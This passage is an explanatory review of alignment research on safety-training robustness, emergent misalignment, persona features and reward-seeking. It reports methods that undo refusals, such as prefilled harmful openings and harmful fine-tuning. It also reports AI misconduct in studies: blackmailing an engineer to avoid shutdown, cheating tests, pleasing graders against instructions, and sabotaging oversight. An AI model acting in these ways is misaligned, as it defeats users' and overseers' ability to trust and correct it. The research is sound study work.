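| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
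|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Twists never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models looked the same before retraining, but the two with suppressed twists recovered the skill much faster than the control, which had never learned it, picked it up. The samples were probably small, since almost all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, but the control was behind at both 30 and 300 steps. It had caught up by 3,000 steps, so a model that has never learned a simple skill can still learn it in retraining but takes longer to show it.

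### The first few tokens of an answer

In large models, much of the suppression happens at the start of an answer. Lin's team had already found that base and chat models differ most in the first few tokens of their answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on 330 harmful requests. The chat model began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Base models have already learned that a refusal usually follows such words, so safety training can get most of its effect by making these openings likely.

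The weakness of this shortcut is clear if we split up the probability of a harmful answer:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely just by making its opening unlikely. When Qi and colleagues started the chat model's answer with five tokens of a harmful reply, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

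The reweighting formula alone doesn't predict this. Suppose that after a harmful opening, the base model turns back and refuses once in a thousand times, and the reward for doing so is 1 higher than for continuing. With β = 0.1, the formula predicts that the trained model would turn back 96% of the time. But once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening during training, so training rarely reinforces turning back.

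Qi and colleagues gave the model that practice. They fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests, each with an answer that in half the cases began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The table shows how often different ways of getting around the safety training succeeded:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun harmfully, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
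| Answer already begun harmfully, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompts optimised by a program | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. So shallow suppression comes partly from flaws in the training data, and a small amount of better data can correct much of it. But the optimised prompts still worked nearly one time in five.

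Two later papers support this reading. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training in stages suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models recognise harmful text more clearly the further an answer goes, though this recognition shows up mainly when researchers insert the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even when it has the information it needs to stop.

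Further training can undo suppression much more thoroughly than a prompt can. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a small set of harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. Fine-tuning it to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23.4%, although nothing in that data was harmful. Penalising changes to the first five tokens of each answer kept the two rates at 4.6% and 3.2%. A company can enforce this penalty when customers fine-tune a model through its service, but not once anyone can download the weights.

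### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models behave as if attached to their pretraining data by a spring. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training data and prove that training on a small additional dataset worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The largest K2-Horizon model had about 50 times as much data in pretraining and mid-training as in SFT. By this theorem, further training should worsen its fit to the SFT data roughly 50 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining and mid-training data.

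The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together and that their probabilities follow a particular kind of power law. Real training uses the datasets in sequence, and the most recent one can have influence far out of proportion to its size. The experiments are therefore more important than the proof.

Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on text generated by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. But the two losses come from different texts, so some of the gap could arise because the earlier checkpoint's text was easier to predict.

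In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the early fall was steeper in the larger ones. Among TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens, it was steeper in those with more pretraining.

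This shows that good behaviour can be fragile, but it is weaker evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. The second round of examples trained the models directly to behave badly, so their scores would have fallen even without such a tendency. Springer's finding that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights could also explain the TinyLlama result.

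Reversing the training doesn't restore the original model either. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) retrained fine-tuned models until their behaviour scores matched the base model's again. The retrained models still gave the original fine-tuning data a higher probability than the base model did, and the difference generally grew with the amount of earlier fine-tuning. They also relearned the fine-tuned behaviour faster. So desired behaviour, like unwanted behaviour, can remain in a model after training suppresses it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the spring account to individual examples, and argues that examples furthest from a model's current predictions do the most to undo its safety training.

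### Knowledge that a model never learned

Tests of ordinary behaviour can't establish that a behaviour is gone. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model can pass a limited set of tests and still behave differently outside them. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, models pretrained on different curricula wrote equally well-behaved answers after fine-tuning, but direct probing drew more bad completions from one group than from the other. Trying to retrain the behaviour is a more demanding test, because a suppressed ability tends to return quickly.

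O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this test to compare suppressing knowledge with leaving it out. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They asked the models about related but harmless facts to avoid testing dangerous knowledge directly. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to check the flagged mid-training documents and removed only 5.0% of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

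The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers had undone existing post-training safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. For comparison, they tested a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of the biology.

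Filtering no longer protects a model once someone supplies the missing information. Filtered models answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool could use facts it had never learned. The scrambling method made models worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every combination failed when the team both retrained a model and gave it the passage.

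There are other reasons for caution. The test was multiple-choice, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version, so the team removed questions that models could guess. The models were also small and had no instruction tuning. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for an attacker who can already run 100. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, since the benchmark and its accompanying text cost more than $200,000 to make.

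The children's-story control relearned its missing skill within 3,000 steps, while these models still lacked theirs after 10,000. This is probably because a plot twist is a single habit, whereas learning biology means learning many separate facts. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why filtering has worked less well for toxic text. They cite Maini and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training. A model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it, but it can refuse to discuss a dangerous fact without knowing it.

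### Pretraining text about AI

Developers can also add text to pretraining to influence how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what they read about AI. One read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two read ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The team then described a situation to each model and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad one:

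| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing the discussion of AI, and it helped just as much in situations that the documents didn't cover. Adding bad examples made a small difference that didn't carry over to other situations.

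All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25, so most of the effect remained. Oddly, the model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target a behaviour the model has seen often, which would fit Maini's result.

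The content of the good examples may have mattered more than when the model saw them. Adding 500 million tokens of these examples in the last 1% of base-model training gave a bad-action rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout, so these results don't show that the effect had to come from early pretraining. Post-training might also have produced the effect with different examples. SFT used about 4 billion tokens, but its safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, while the test concerned matters such as deception and seeking power.

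The test also differs greatly from real conduct, because the models only chose between two written options and did not have to plan or act. They were too small for realistic tasks. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of post-training. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in other situations too.

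### What is worth settling in pretraining

The case for filtering pretraining data is strongest for specific dangerous knowledge, especially in models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't recall the copies or control what others train them on. Filtering takes little compute, but it can remove useful documents along with dangerous ones. It also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users, and putting it back requires more training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could instead give trusted users access to a separate database containing that knowledge.

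A model's general expectations about how an AI behaves are also worth shaping before post-training, and adding examples late means this takes fairly little compute. In Tice's experiment, models trained with good examples averaged 45% to 47% across seven ability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. Each kind of model was trained only once, so some of that loss could be chance.

Rules about which requests to refuse are better taught in post-training, because developers often need to revise them and the model needs some knowledge of harmful text to apply them. Training on answers that recover from a bad start can make refusals much more robust. But if a harmful ability remains in the base model, refusal training alone won't protect against someone who can retrain the weights.

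## Why can training on a narrow task change behaviour everywhere?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. If post-training selected behaviours one at a time, training on coding requests would not have changed the model's answers on other subjects.

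### From insecure code to bad advice

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's data set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had a security flaw. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model fine-tuned on this data told a bored user to try taking random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

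*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls that narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The change therefore depended on both the flaws in the code and the assistant's apparent reason for writing it.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical.

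| Training | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| SFT on incorrect advice or insecure code | Broad misalignment |
| SFT on correct advice or secure code | None |
| SFT on incorrect advice, in a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards incorrect advice | Broad misalignment |
| Exploiting flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks | More deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment |

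A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonish ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

The reinforcement learning result matters most for the claim that post-training selects among abilities the model already has. In SFT, the trained model might have learned the tone and attitude of the model that wrote the bad advice, along with its errors, but a reward carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

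### Shifting weight among characters

The leading explanation is the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues describe. In this model, a training example makes the assistant more like a character who would give that answer to that prompt. For example, someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to wish them harm in other ways, so training on such code would also make the assistant more malicious in other tasks.

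Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a model gives 99.9% of the weight to a conscientious programmer, who leaves this kind of flaw in 5% of tasks, and 0.1% to a malicious one, who does so in 50%. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by ten. After three examples the two characters are about equally likely, and after six the malicious one is about a thousand times as likely. The malicious character also gives bad medical advice, so the model's answers change even on subjects the training didn't cover.

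Now suppose the user asks for flawed code to use in a security class. Both characters would provide it, so the answer is no evidence about which of them is writing, and the weights stay the same. Developers can use this deliberately through inoculation prompting, in which they keep the undesired answers in the training data but change the prompts to ask for them. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code in this way don't become broadly misaligned.

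The account also covers results that don't involve malice. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

The arithmetic can't be literally right. If each example multiplied the odds of the malicious character by ten, 6,000 examples would multiply them by 10^6,000. Even if each harmless example divided the odds by ten, 200 of them would undo only a factor of 10^200. Yet Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Training evidently doesn't combine evidence according to Bayes' rule, and recent examples can outweigh a much larger number of earlier ones. The account is still useful for predicting the direction in which behaviour will change.

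Some direct evidence also suggests that the characters come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the words of an assistant taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. But the prompt supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result is better evidence of where the model finds material for a character than of what it would do unprompted.

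### Characters in a network's activity

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into many features, each active on only a small share of text. They trained it on activity recorded while GPT-4o processed pretraining text, because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then artificially strengthened each of these features in the original model to see which changed its behaviour.

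Ten features had strong effects. Strengthening the most effective one, which the team calls the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also distinguished the aligned models from the misaligned ones. After training on bad advice, some reasoning models named such characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona and DAN, a character users had invented to get round ChatGPT's rules.

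*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but showing that such stories created them would require pretraining a model without the stories. The closest existing experiment is Tice's, in which adding stories about well-behaved AI to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

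A feature found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning could reflect the misalignment rather than cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and comparing interventions on them with interventions on matched random directions. The paper also cites work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. This would be expected if narrow training strengthens an existing disposition, since the models would be less likely to converge if training created a new disposition in each one.

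### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. Erosion does happen, as when fine-tuning on harmless summaries weakened Llama 2's refusals. But if it were the whole explanation, narrow fine-tuning would not make a model without safety training more misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o never trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning on bad advice, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as replies to vulnerable users. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same fine-tuning. Erosion also doesn't easily explain why fine-tuning on correct advice did no harm.

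*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning instead blurs the distinctions between characters. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as the base model does when it plays various characters. If the assistant still turned harmful, that would suggest weight can shift among characters without any collapse. The model in Wang's experiment recovered with 200 examples, which seems too few to rebuild a lost range of characters. This favours a shift, though the loss could have been shallow.

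Reinforcement learning might also distort the assistant's existing character instead of switching to another one. A comment on the forum version of the post by Marks and colleagues contrasts their account with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which large-scale reinforcement learning has this effect. The distorted character would combine traits in ways that resemble nobody in the pretraining text, whereas switching would produce recognisable types such as the villain or the Victorian.

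The result that is hardest to explain with a simple version of the persona account comes from a team led by Richard Qi at Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which a model could pass only by cheating. The resulting model cheated often, but in ordinary conversations it behaved no worse than the normal Claude and still refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. It dropped such refusals only when the prompt said that a grader would score the answer and the grader was clearly visible.

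Cheating on tests therefore didn't turn the assistant into a villain, even though inserting security flaws had. Astral Codex Ten suggests that cheating to pass a test has an innocent explanation, much like writing insecure code for a class. The forum writer nostalgebraist instead distinguishes reflexes from plans. On this view, a reflex, such as a clickbait writing style, carries over from training to everyday use, while a plan to cheat appears only where cheating is rewarded. The persona account can explain Qi's result by adding a character who games tests but is otherwise decent. That flexibility is a weakness, because the account yields firm predictions only when people can agree beforehand which character a training example suggests.

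### How far good behaviour spreads

Good behaviour can spread too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small share of conversations rewarding traits such as truthfulness and concern for well-being to a model's reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training only on health conversations improved results on tests of deception and reward gaming, and training without any health or science data improved results on health tests.

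In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which training data spread good behaviour furthest. They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, blackmailing an engineer would prevent a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail up to 96% of the time in such tests, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company attributes this behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself.

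Training an older model directly on cases like the test lowered its blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. When the model's answers also included its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. The team then trained on examples less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Direct training on test-like cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

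This fits the persona account quite well. Many characters would decline to blackmail an engineer, including one who declines only because it suspects a test. An answer that gives reasons rules out more of these characters, and when the assistant is advising somebody else, there is little reason to suspect that it is protecting itself. But the fall from 15% to 3% may have a simpler explanation. The added reasoning may have taught the model to deliberate in dilemmas, which would help whatever character it was playing.

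However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov's results, in which the obvious training data transferred badly. The persona account suggests why training on bad examples might generalize more easily than training on good ones. Most people would already expect a well-behaved answer from an assistant, so training on one does little to change the weights, whereas a few malicious answers can change them a great deal because they are surprising.

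### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a disposition that nobody demonstrated or asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of its examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

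A model that seeks reward and a model that wants to do the task well usually behave identically, because graders mostly reward good work. The team therefore set the grader against somebody else. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward one coding style and the company's leadership prefers another. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

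grader gap = (use of a style when the grader likes it and leadership doesn't) − (use of the same style when leadership likes it and the grader doesn't)

If the two copies use the style 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points. If the model simply tends to use the style, both copies use it equally often, and the gap is zero.

The team applied this to several checkpoints from one o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed close to zero, so the model had not just become more obedient. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Here too, what the model had read about the grader affected whether it kept its promise much more at a late checkpoint than at an early one.

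The gap was larger, as it should be if the measure works, on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards (86 points, compared with 33 for the original). But the main result comes from a single run, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect when repeating the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR. This kind of training therefore does not always produce reward-seeking.

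The o3 result counts against the claim that post-training only selects among behaviours learned in pretraining, but doesn't refute it. Although the base model could hardly have learned about o3's particular graders from web text, it could easily have learned about students who write whatever the examiner wants to read, and reinforcement learning may have made that pattern common. The checkpoints all come from the reinforcement learning run, so they don't show how strong the tendency was in the base model.

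### How an unrewarded trait becomes common

The mathematics of selection shows how this can happen. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose one round of training multiplies the probability of each answer y by a factor w(y) and then rescales:

π′(y) = π(y) w(y) / w̄

where w̄ is the average of w over the model's answers. Let z(y) be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

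Σ π′(y) z(y) − Σ π(y) z(y) = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The covariance is positive whenever answers with the trait tend to earn more reward, whether or not the trait is the reason.

Suppose a model considers the grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. Training only on the successful attempts raises the share that consider the grader to 0.06/0.51, or 11.8%. Each round multiplies the odds by 1.2, so if the success rates stay the same, the model considers the grader in 81% of its attempts after 20 rounds, even though no one rewarded it for doing so.

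If no answer shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* illustrates this with a table of probabilities, one for each answer. This result is the clearest theoretical support for the view that reinforcement learning only selects. A real network is different because its answers share weights. In Wang's experiments, reasoning models rewarded for bad advice in a few subjects also changed how they answered questions they had never practised. So if post-training selects, it must often select among dispositions that each affect many kinds of answer.

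Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more detailed framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough.

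Training in varied environments can favour a general habit over a trick that works in only one. Suppose the habit is pleasing the grader, and it starts out a million times rarer than the trick. Each round in which either one helps multiplies its odds by 1.2. After 100 rounds in the trick's environment, both have grown equally, so the habit is still a million times rarer. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly across ten environments, the trick helps in only ten rounds, while the habit helps in all 100. The extra 90 rounds multiply the habit's odds by about 13 million, so it ends up about 13 times as common as the trick.

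In this example, both strategies were available before reinforcement learning began, and the choice of training environments determined which one became dominant. The difference between o3 and Olmo 3 might have a similar cause, but the models also differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments with the same compute, and measure the grader gap in each copy.
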